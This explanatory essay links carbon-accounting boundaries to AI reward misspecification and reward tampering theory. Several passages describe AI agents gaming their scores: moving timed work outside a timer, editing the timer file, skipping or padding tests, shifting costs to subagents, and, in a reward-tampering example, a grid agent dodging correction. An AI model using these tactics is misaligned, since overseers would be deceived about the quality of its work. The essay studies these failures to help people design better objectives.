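# Agents that choose the accounting boundary of their own objective

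## What an accounting boundary is and how an agent can move it

An accounting boundary separates the effects that an objective or report counts from those it ignores. A company that promises to halve its greenhouse gas emissions has to decide whether to count only the emissions from its own boilers and vehicles or also those of its suppliers. A programmer who trains software to finish a job quickly has to decide when to start the clock and which machines to time. In both cases, the party being scored may be able to improve its score by shifting work outside the boundary or by getting the boundary redrawn.

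An *agent* here is anything that chooses among actions and receives a score for the results, such as a firm with an emissions target or an artificial intelligence (AI) program in training. Treating the two alike is an analogy, since a firm, unlike a program, consists of people who answer to investors, auditors and regulators. But carbon accountants have argued for decades about where to set the accounting boundary, and their vocabulary is precise enough to use here.

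### Objectives and proxies

An objective ranks outcomes from better to worse, usually by giving each a number, which AI researchers call a reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a true reward function expresses what the designer prefers. It is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent works to raise a proxy reward, or proxy objective, which is a measurable function that approximates it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, build the proxy from human ratings, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers.

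By the survey's test, a proxy is misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the designer. Errors in its values are harmless if they leave the ranking unchanged, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light still ranks people correctly by weight.

Leaving things out is one of several ways to get the ranking wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes it from two others. Misweighting means that the proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, as when a traffic controller's score gives too little weight to hard acceleration. An ontological error means that the proxy uses a different stand-in for the same concept, such as average vehicle speed instead of average commuting time. A scope error, the one that concerns boundaries, means that the proxy measures too small a domain of space or time. For example, a city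 that cannot afford to monitor speeds on every road monitors only the highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The paper also reports a traffic simulation in which the agents' score covered only speeds near a merge. Larger models did worse on the true objective, which was short commutes with gentle acceleration.

### The terms of carbon accounting

Carbon accountants use different methods to assess products and companies. For products they use life-cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up environmental impacts over a product's whole life. In *Environmental management* (2006), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) counts that life from the acquisition of raw materials to final disposal. An assessor cannot trace everything, so each study needs a system boundary. An amendment, ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), defines this boundary as a set of criteria that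 determine which processes belong to the product system.

The results are also expressed per functional unit, which is a fixed quantity of service. To compare a car with a bus, for instance, the course page *Functional unit and reference flow* suggests moving one person over 10 kilometres. A Danish guideline, *The Product, Functional Unit and Reference Flows in LCA*, gives a lighting example in which the unit is 10 square metres lit at 3,000 lux for 50,000 hours. With bulbs that each give 10,000 lumens and last 10,000 hours, this takes 15 bulbs, because three are needed at a time to reach the brightness and each set must be replaced four times. If the bulbs lasted half as long, the same service would take 30, so using less material per bulb would not by itself make them look better.

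For companies, the most widely used rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol). Its *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, upstream and downstream. *What's Scope 3 Good For?* (Condon, 2023) illustrates the scopes with the American retailer Target. Emissions from heating gas and delivery fuel belong in scope 1, and those from generating power for the store lights belong in scope 2. Scope 3 includes emissions from the factory that made the shoes on the shelf and from the fuel a customer burns driving to buy them. The current standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but gives them flexibility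 over whether and how to account for scope 3. *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), GHG Protocol's progress report on a new edition, proposes to end that flexibility.

Before a company can sort its emissions into scopes, it has to decide which operations count as its own. Joint ventures and leases complicate that decision. The rule the company picks is called its consolidation approach. Under equity share, it counts emissions in proportion to its ownership stake. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of operations where it has full authority to introduce and implement operating policies.

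The choice of approach can change a company's reported emissions a good deal without changing what is actually emitted. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Determine Organizational Boundaries* has a table of the share that each approach includes. If a company owns 40 percent of a joint venture and operates it, the company counts 40 percent of the venture's emissions under equity share or financial control, and 100 percent under operational control. A tenant with a building on an operating lease, roughly an ordinary rental, counts none of the building's emissions under equity share or financial control, but counts all of them under operational control if it controls the building.

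### A delivery firm with a target

Write $C$ for the emissions that a target counts, $U$ for those it leaves uncounted, and $T$ for the total, so that

$$T = C + U.$$

The agent's score depends on $C$, but the designer cares about $T$. The harm from leaving $U$ out of the score depends on how the agent can affect $U$ and the accounting boundary.

Sometimes the boundary is fixed but incomplete, and the agent cannot move emissions across it. If $U$ also stays the same whatever the agent does, each tonne cut from $C$ is also cut from $T$, so the proxy ranks the agent's options correctly even though it understates the total. The proxy can rank options wrongly when the agent's choices affect $U$. For example, a firm with a target for its own emissions gets no credit toward that target for persuading a supplier to burn cleaner fuel, and no penalty for placing orders that make the supplier burn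 more.

A fixed boundary becomes a larger problem when the agent can move activities across it. *Relocation* means moving an activity outside a boundary that stays the same. For example, a company can outsource an operation, and if its consolidation approach does not cover that operation, GHG Protocol assigns the emissions to scope 3. *Redefinition* means changing the boundary while the activities stay the same. Both differ from *abatement*, which is a real reduction in the harm or cost that the objective is meant to reduce.

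A hypothetical delivery firm emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 60 from its vans and 40 from its gas-heated depot. Its suppliers emit another 300 tonnes on its behalf, but its target counts only its own emissions. We assume that it delivers the same number of parcels whatever it does, because otherwise losing customers to a rival would look like progress.

The firm could plan its routes better and fill its vans, which would cut its own emissions to 70 and the total to 370. It could instead hire a contractor for most of the routes. Its own emissions would then fall to 50, but the contractor's older vans would emit 60 tonnes on routes that used to emit 50, so the suppliers' figure would rise to 360 and the total to 410. Or it could leave the vans and the depot alone and change its consolidation approach. The firm runs the depot but holds it on an operating lease, so switching from operational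 to financial control would drop the depot's 40 tonnes from the count.

| Plan | Counted (tonnes) | Uncounted (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Abatement: better routes, fuller vans | 70 | 300 | 370 |
| Relocation: contractor with older vans | 50 | 360 | 410 |
| Redefinition: depot leaves the count | 60 | 340 | 400 |

Relocation ranks first on counted emissions, followed by redefinition and then abatement, but the order is reversed for total emissions. The target is therefore misspecified by the survey's test, and a manager who takes it at face value will choose relocation, the only plan of the three that increases total emissions.

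Two measures from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) help to separate the plans. One is a warning sign: the proxy score goes up while an independent measure of the real task goes down. Relocation sets it off, since the firm looks 50 tonnes better and is in truth 10 tonnes worse. Redefinition does not, because the total stays at 400. The paper allows for such cases, noting that an exploit can raise the proxy and leave the quality of the work unchanged. The other measure is the gap between the two scores,

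$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's way of behaving, $\hat{J}$ the proxy score and $J$ the true one. If each tonne scores minus one, the gap for the delivery firm is simply the uncounted emissions. It starts at 300. Abatement leaves it there, redefinition adds 40 and relocation adds 60.

The paper suggests reporting this change from the starting gap, to distinguish a proxy that was inaccurate from the start from one that optimization has made worse. In the example, the 300 tonnes reflect how incomplete the boundary always was, and the growth reflects what the firm did afterwards. The calculation works only because both scores are in tonnes. It also requires someone to measure the suppliers, which the firm did not have to do under its target.

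Real cases are not always this easy to classify. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a concern raised in July 2026 by a member of the working group that is revising the Corporate Standard. The member was concerned that companies could lower their reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, with no change in the underlying emissions. This counts as relocation because the asset crosses the boundary while the rule that sets the boundary does not change. But the same vans may burn the same fuel on the same streets under a different contract. Relocation therefore need not raise total emissions, and someone who looked only at the physical activity could easily mistake it for redefinition.

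An AI agent can have similar options when its score depends on running time, cost or tests passed. Suppose a coding agent's score is the running time of a program. It can find a faster algorithm, which is abatement. It can do the slow part of the work before the timer starts or hand it to an untimed process, which is relocation. If it has permission to edit the file that contains the timer, it can change which lines the timer covers, which is redefinition. AI researchers call it reward tampering when an agent raises its score by altering the process that computes it. An agent with a spending limit might pass work to a subagent, a second program that it starts or hires, whose costs are charged to a different account. An agent that needs every test to pass might fix the fault or mark the failing test to be skipped. These examples are illustrations, but developers have seen real cases like them.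 One difference that probably matters in practice is that a company like the delivery firm has to announce a new reporting policy when it changes its consolidation approach, while an agent may need to change only one line of a file.

### Where the line can run

The delivery firm's boundary follows ownership and control. So do the three scopes, and Condon objects that they therefore inherit "the arbitrariness of firm boundaries", since a company that outsources a high-risk process may still be exposed to the risk. The city that monitors only its highways has drawn its boundary in space. A boundary in time leaves out whatever happens after the measurement ends, such as a landfill leak in the year after an assessment's horizon. A boundary can also be set by quantity, when a rule lets an assessor leave out anything small enough. The draft revision of the Corporate Standard would let companies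 exclude up to 1 percent of emissions in each of scopes 1 and 2. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to consult the public in the second quarter of 2027 on a single standard written jointly with ISO.

An agent can move things outside the boundary along each of these dimensions. It can divert traffic to another street, delay a cost until the measuring period ends, or use a contract to put an activity under another company's name. If a rule tests each source separately against a threshold, the agent can split a large source into several small ones that each fall below it.

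Life-cycle assessors also have to set boundaries that fit this scheme less well. In *Choice of system boundaries in life cycle assessment*, Tillman, Ekvall and colleagues (1994) list geography, time horizon, and the borders between technology and nature, between making a product and making the machines that make it, and between one product's life cycle and those of related products. The delivery firm, for example, would have to decide whether to count the emissions from building its vans. Tillman and colleagues conclude that processes outside the main chain of production often influence the result more than details within it, so an assessor can carefully measure everything inside the boundary and still get a misleading answer.

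Widening the boundary to include everything is not an option either. Gillenwater (2025), in *What is GHG Accounting?*, argues that no objective definition of a complete value chain exists. One of his examples is a cotton grower whose crop is made into socks. People wash the socks in water from gas heaters, and the heaters' emissions are in the grower's downstream value chain, although the grower could neither measure them accurately nor plausibly go into the water-heater business. ISO (1997) conceded in an early edition of its standard that setting system boundaries "may be subjective". Weidema, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *On the boundary between economy and environment in life cycle assessment*, show that the calculation works without a boundary between the two, so analysts can ignore it or choose it freely to suit a study.

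That freedom has limits. Tillman and colleagues require a boundary to be relevant to the purpose of the assessment. For comparisons between companies, Gillenwater is more definite and says an industry's boundary should reach far enough that a company that outsources as much as it can is comparable with one that does everything itself. For the delivery firm, this would mean counting the contractor's vans, since plenty of delivery firms run their own. Hiring the contractor would then raise the counted figure from 100 tonnes to 110, and the plan would lose its appeal, even if most of the other 300 tonnes stayed outside the boundary.

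A change of boundary does not prove bad faith either. EPA gives consistency with financial reporting as a reason to choose financial control. The draft revision of the Corporate Standard also recommends financial control, with separate reporting of operations under operational control where financial control alone gives an incomplete picture. An honest delivery firm and a dishonest one could make the same switch and publish the same 60 tonnes. Either would mislead its readers if it compared that figure with last year's 100 tonnes and announced a 40 percent cut.

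## What theory says about objectives that leave things out

An accounting boundary can do harm even if nobody moves it. When the delivery firm hired a contractor with older vans, its target did not change, but total emissions rose. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of such cases, in which a designer specifies an incomplete objective once and an agent pursues it indefinitely. The paper proves that under some conditions the designer ends up worse off than before the agent started. Whether those are the right conditions is disputed.

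### The attribute model

In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A utility function $U$ gives the overall value of any combination. Resources are limited, so a cost function $C$, which rises with every attribute, has to stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a lower bound.

The person can act only through a robot, which is the paper's word for any AI agent. The robot receives a proxy objective that depends on $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$. Those $J$ attributes lie inside the accounting boundary, and the unmentioned attributes lie outside it. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the resource limit, and eventually makes the proxy score as high as possible. The model does not specify which route the robot takes.

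By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose one unmentioned attribute were still above its lower bound. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does count, which would raise the score. Because the robot could still raise the score, it cannot have settled on that state. For the delivery firm, this would mean increasing its suppliers' emissions as long as doing so reduced its own at all, no matter how much larger the increase was than the reduction.

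The theorem does not show that anyone is worse off, since the attributes that gained may be worth more than those that lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the danger with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

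Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The robot could then raise the two counted attributes together and, once the spare resources run out, lower diversity and well-being together.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
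| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete proxy works well for a long stretch, and even takes the system through the best possible state. But the robot doesn't stop there, because the proxy score keeps rising. The last step has the worst trade-off, giving up one full unit each of diversity and well-being to gain about 0.07 of each counted attribute.

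### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns losses of any size. For a utility level $u$, take all the states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every $u$, which means that it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any one direction either exhausts the available resources or leads to a state worth less than $u$.

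Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm is guaranteed exactly when this condition holds. The guarantee covers any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it counts, any attribute it omits, and any utility level $u$, however low. If the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough, the robot eventually drives utility down to $u$ or less.

The content example does not go that far, although the paper presents it as a case of the theorem. A sum of squares rises again when an attribute goes below zero, so making diversity negative would use up resources instead of freeing them. The robot would therefore never push diversity below zero, and utility would stop falling at 14.1.

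### Neth's objection and his alternative

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to add because it is both too weak and too strong.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee a loss, because a lower bound on the attributes can prevent one. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and utility is $x + y$. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources limit $2^x + 2^y$ to 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximizing it raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, which leaves utility at about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

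Lowering the bound in this example shows what Theorem 2 establishes. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would end near −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the bound has to be low enough, so Neth's point does not refute the theorem. But it means that anyone applying the theorem to a real case has to know how far the omitted things can fall.

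Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function that is bounded below, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. For any $u$ below that limit, every state is worth at least $u$, so the set in the theorem contains everything the cost function allows, including states with arbitrarily low attributes. That set is not compact. Yet a limit on how bad things can get does not make proxies safe. Neth rescales the utilities in his example to lie between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped curve that keeps their order. Compactness then fails, but the robot goes to the same corner, which is still worse than the best state.

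He proposes two conditions instead. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound in every feasible state with the highest possible utility. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy puts all unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds, so it cannot lead to the best state when Minimal Balance holds. The person may still end up better off than at the start, as the one who began with 2 of each did.

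*Actual Balance* holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the status quo. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave the person worse off than doing nothing. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded". His example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. It could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless ones would make up for the lost significance.

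Both conditions also require less of the utility function than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the content example shows. With diversity at zero and the other three attributes at about 5.8 each, utility is 17.3, which is above the starting 16. The same is true with well-being at zero instead, so Actual Balance does not hold. Maximizing the proxy still does harm because it takes both diversity and well-being to zero at once. When a boundary omits several things, checking them one at a time can therefore miss the damage.

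Neth also measures how much utility maximizing a proxy loses. The ideal loss is the gap between the best possible utility and the utility where the proxy is highest, and the actual loss is the gap between the starting utility and that same point. In the content example, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9. The ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up to find and maximize the true objective instead.

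### Partial neglect

All of this assumes a robot that gives the unmentioned attributes no weight. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study an agent that pursues partly the score and partly the designer's goal. They build on a 1991 proof by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure, and they also assume diminishing returns to effort. Their agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions of its work but does not always abandon them.

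For example, suppose that two dimensions matter equally, that quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and that the score covers only one of them. An agent that gives equal weight to the score and the designer's goal puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured dimension, although an even split would be best. Total quality falls by about 5 percent. An agent that followed only the score would put all its effort into the measured dimension, and total quality would fall by 29 percent.

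Wang and Huang add that a fixed evaluation covers a smaller share of quality as an agent gets more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds a dimension on which the work can fail. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero. An evaluation that covers a small share might still cover most of what matters, because this count doesn't weight dimensions by importance.

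### Why a complete list is not enough

An objective that counts every attribute the person cares about can still lead to bad outcomes if it trades those attributes off differently than the person would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attribute model to such proxies. It proves that, if the set of feasible states is bounded, a proxy of this kind can drive the person's utility down to a level $\eta$ or lower exactly when there is a feasible state worth $\eta$ or less to the person in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

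In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI agent includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on each. Some proxies that rise with both are still highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

The content example can go wrong in the same way. If the proxy counts all four attributes but gives ad revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, the robot takes ad revenue almost to 10 and the rest almost to zero. Utility ends at about 10.3, well below the 14.1 that the robot reached when the proxy left out two of the attributes. So misweighting, as Pan and colleagues call it, can do more harm than omission. Extending a boundary helps only if the new items get sensible weights. The delivery firm can choose these weights more easily, because a tonne of carbon dioxide from a supplier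 counts the same as one from its own vans.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. The most extreme case, in which the proxy leads to the worst feasible state, also requires an oddly shaped set of feasible states that they call "not terribly natural".

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a reason to doubt that designers could get a fixed objective fully right. It proves a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound grows with the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the first is unattainable. For a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and there might be millions or billions of fallbacks. The main proof makes the unrealistic assumption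 that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper uses a simplified model of similar outcomes to argue that relaxing this assumption would not help much.

### Changing the proxy

If no fixed proxy is safe to maximize forever, the designer can revise it along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method uses what they call the sensitivity of an attribute, which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

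$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}.$$

In the content example, each attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so an attribute matters more when it is scarce. At the start, ad revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.25, against 0.08 for the other two, so a proxy that counts only the first two is the right choice. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and optimizing that proxy further brings no more benefit.

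By Theorem 3, if a proxy is made of the most sensitive attributes, every gain in proxy score close to the current state is also a gain in utility. The theorem assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only as far as it needs to. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in score, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch the robot off at once. The designer also has to revise the proxy before the robot moves too far from the current state, which limits how fast the robot may change the world.

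The designer can also forbid the robot to change the unmentioned attributes. In the content example, the robot then stops at a utility of 19.5, when the spare resources run out. Combining the two methods can reach the best state. In each round, the designer has the robot trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes while the others are held constant, then picks a new pair. If the robot finishes each trade before the next begins, four rounds raise the content system's utility from 16 to 20.

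Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem. The designer used a proxy because some attributes were hard or impossible to measure, but the method may need any of them in the proxy at some point, and the robot has to hold constant those left out. Working out sensitivities also requires measuring true utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes help.

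Developers of language models already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. They can also collect fresh human judgments and replace the reward model as they go. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) predicts what this achieves when training proceeds in $k$ equal rounds:

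$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Here $R$ is the score from a "gold" reward model that stands in for the true objective, $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. Going from one round to three adds as much as going from three to nine.

Revision does not fix errors captured by $\alpha$. These include the regressional kind described in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), in which selecting the highest scores also selects the errors that happened to raise them most. The losses in the attribute model look more like the paper's extremal kind, in which optimization pushes the world into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

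Simulations with a gold reward model suggest that revision helps up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated it. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original language model, which left less room for optimization.

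### Stopping in time

Neth suggests maximizing the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then switching the agent off and looking for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have a cause unrelated to the agent. The agent must also allow people to switch it off. The method does not guarantee any gain, since true utility may fall from the first step.

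*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls, without observing the true reward. The designer has to supply an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how far they differ. As training continues, each further change in behaviour increases the proxy reward by less. Training stops when the gain is so small that some true reward within that angle of the proxy could be falling.

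The experiments tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks, of up to 512 states. Training on the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss occurs because the rule guards against the worst case, so it stops training even when the true reward would have kept rising. If the designer sets the angle too low, the protection can fail completely.

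*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar compromise by limiting how hard the agent optimizes. It proves, under a mild condition, that however little information a designer can provide, some proxy used at some level of optimization pressure does better than acting with no information. The proof does not establish how much pressure is right, and a weaker optimizer also gives up some of the good it could have done.

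### The long run and the fixed boundary

The theorems about omitted attributes describe where optimization ends up, but not how soon it gets there. Neth notes that working out the timing requires further assumptions about the route. An agent that stops early, or a firm whose target expires after five years, may never reach the stage where the proxy does harm. Events outside the model could also speed up the decline or prevent it. Designers cannot use the theorems to work out how much a particular boundary omits. They have to measure it, as with emissions in a company's supply chain.

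The robot in the model also cannot change the boundary, because only the designer can choose or revise the attributes in the proxy. The robot can deplete everything the proxy leaves out, as the delivery firm did when it hired the contractor. But it cannot remove an attribute from the proxy, which is what the firm did when it stopped counting its depot.

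## What theory says about agents that can change what is counted

Unlike the robot in the attribute model, many real agents can influence what their objective counts. A company chooses its consolidation approach, and a coding agent may write or delete the tests it has to pass.

### Choosing the counted set

A little arithmetic, offered as an illustration and not as a published result, shows which way such an agent will move the boundary. Suppose its work causes losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, none of them negative, and its score is minus the sum of the losses in a counted set $S$:

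$$\text{score} = -\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i.$$

Dropping item $i$ from $S$ raises the score by $\ell_i$, so doing so never lowers the score. If the rules require some items and leave the others optional, the agent counts only the required ones, which is the smallest permitted set. If the items are benefits, it counts the largest permitted set for the same reason. If the score is benefits minus losses, it counts the optional benefits and drops the optional losses.

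When the objective is an average, an agent can raise it by removing low-scoring items or adding high-scoring ones. If $n$ items have an average of $\mu$, removing one with value $x$ changes the average by $(\mu - x)/(n-1)$, so the agent gains by dropping anything below average. For example, a program that passes 8 of 10 tests scores 80 percent. If the agent skips the two failures, the score rises to 100 percent. If it adds ten easy tests that the program passes, the score rises to 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The program is the same in all three cases. A rule against deleting tests would prevent the skipping but not the padding, which could easily be mistaken for thorough testing.

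### When moving is cheaper than abating

Changing what is counted usually costs something, and so does a real improvement. Suppose an agent pays a charge $p$ for each counted unit of loss. It can leave a unit alone and pay $p$, abate it at cost $a$, or move it outside the boundary at cost $m$. It will choose whichever gives

$$\min(p,\ a,\ m).$$

This expression leaves out the loss that a unit causes after the move. Suppose the delivery firm pays 50 euros per counted tonne, cutting a tonne costs 30 euros, and handing a tonne's worth of routes to the contractor costs 10. The firm hands over the routes. The contractor's older vans emit 1.2 tonnes for every tonne they replace, so total emissions rise by 0.2 tonnes, whereas cutting the tonne would have lowered them by one.

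A higher charge would not help. At 500 euros per tonne, moving is still 20 euros cheaper than abating. At 5 euros the firm would have left its emissions alone, so raising the charge from 5 to 50 increases total emissions. Making the move more expensive does help. If the firm also had to pay the charge on the contractor's emissions, moving a tonne would cost 70 euros, and the firm would abate.

In practice the cheapest tonnes to cut may cost very little, so a firm would probably cut some tonnes and move others. It would cut emissions as long as the next tonne cost less than 10 euros to cut, and then move the rest. The cost of moving therefore limits what the firm will pay for abatement.

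Redefinition can take even less effort, because the effort may not depend on how much is removed. One change in reporting policy removes all 40 of the depot's tonnes from the count, and the same change would remove 4,000.

### Drawing the incentive

Researchers who study agents' incentives use causal influence diagrams to find which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. Such a diagram has a square for each decision, a diamond for each quantity the agent tries to maximize, and a circle for each other relevant variable. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

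*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because they can do nothing about it. Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive to control anything it would benefit from controlling, even if it couldn't, so a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once.

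*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls the newer concept an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some situation can arise in which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total score, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what it knows when it decides, and $d$ is another decision it could have made. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the score the agent would get if it still made its optimal decision but $X$ alone took the value it would have had under $d$. If the two sides differ, part of the agent's score depends on how its decision affects $X$.

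A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the score through $X$, and we can check for that chain without calculating anything. A missing chain rules out the incentive. Finding a chain doesn't establish that the incentive exists, though, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

In a diagram of the delivery firm, three such chains lead from the manager's decision to the counted total. One runs through the quantity of fuel burned (abatement), another through who operates the vans (relocation), and the third through the boundary (redefinition). The designer wants the firm to use only the chain through fuel, but the criterion treats all three alike.

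The definition gives the same answer for the boundary. Suppose the firm's only choice is whether to keep operational control or switch to financial control. Switching gives the best score, −60. If the boundary went back to operational control and everything else stayed as it was after the switch, the score would be −100. The two scores differ, so the firm has an instrumental control incentive over the boundary.

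### Reward tampering

The closest problem AI theorists have studied in depth is reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward function the designer intends from the one the system actually runs, which is typically a program on a nearby computer. An agent that can affect this program may get more reward by changing it than by doing its task.

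Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. They start the wrong way round, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, both parameters take their intended values. Two other squares each flip one parameter whenever the agent steps on them.

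An ordinary agent that maximizes its reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, while the intended reward is −1.

Whether this counts as tampering depends on what the designer assumed. In the example, the designer assumes that the agent will not walk around the user to avoid correction or step on the squares that flip the parameters. Everitt and colleagues call these assumptions the intended conditions. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by violating one of these conditions. Identifying tampering therefore requires knowing which squares represent the reward function and what the designer expected, as well as the grid's rules.

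The paper treats tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

### How choosing a boundary differs from tampering

Choosing a boundary resembles tampering because in both cases the agent raises its score by changing how the score is computed, and the causal diagrams have the same form. But an agent can choose a boundary without altering any code, and the rules may allow the choice. The delivery firm, for example, picks from the consolidation approaches that the GHG Protocol publishes. Under the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, switching boundaries is tampering only if whoever set the target assumed that the boundary would stay fixed. If they never thought about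 the boundary, the switch doesn't violate any condition they intended.

The same gap exists for the reward function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues allow a reward function's observations to vary within an intended range, as they do when a robot turns its head. A cleaning robot could turn its camera away from a spill, stay within that range, and still remove the spill from its score.

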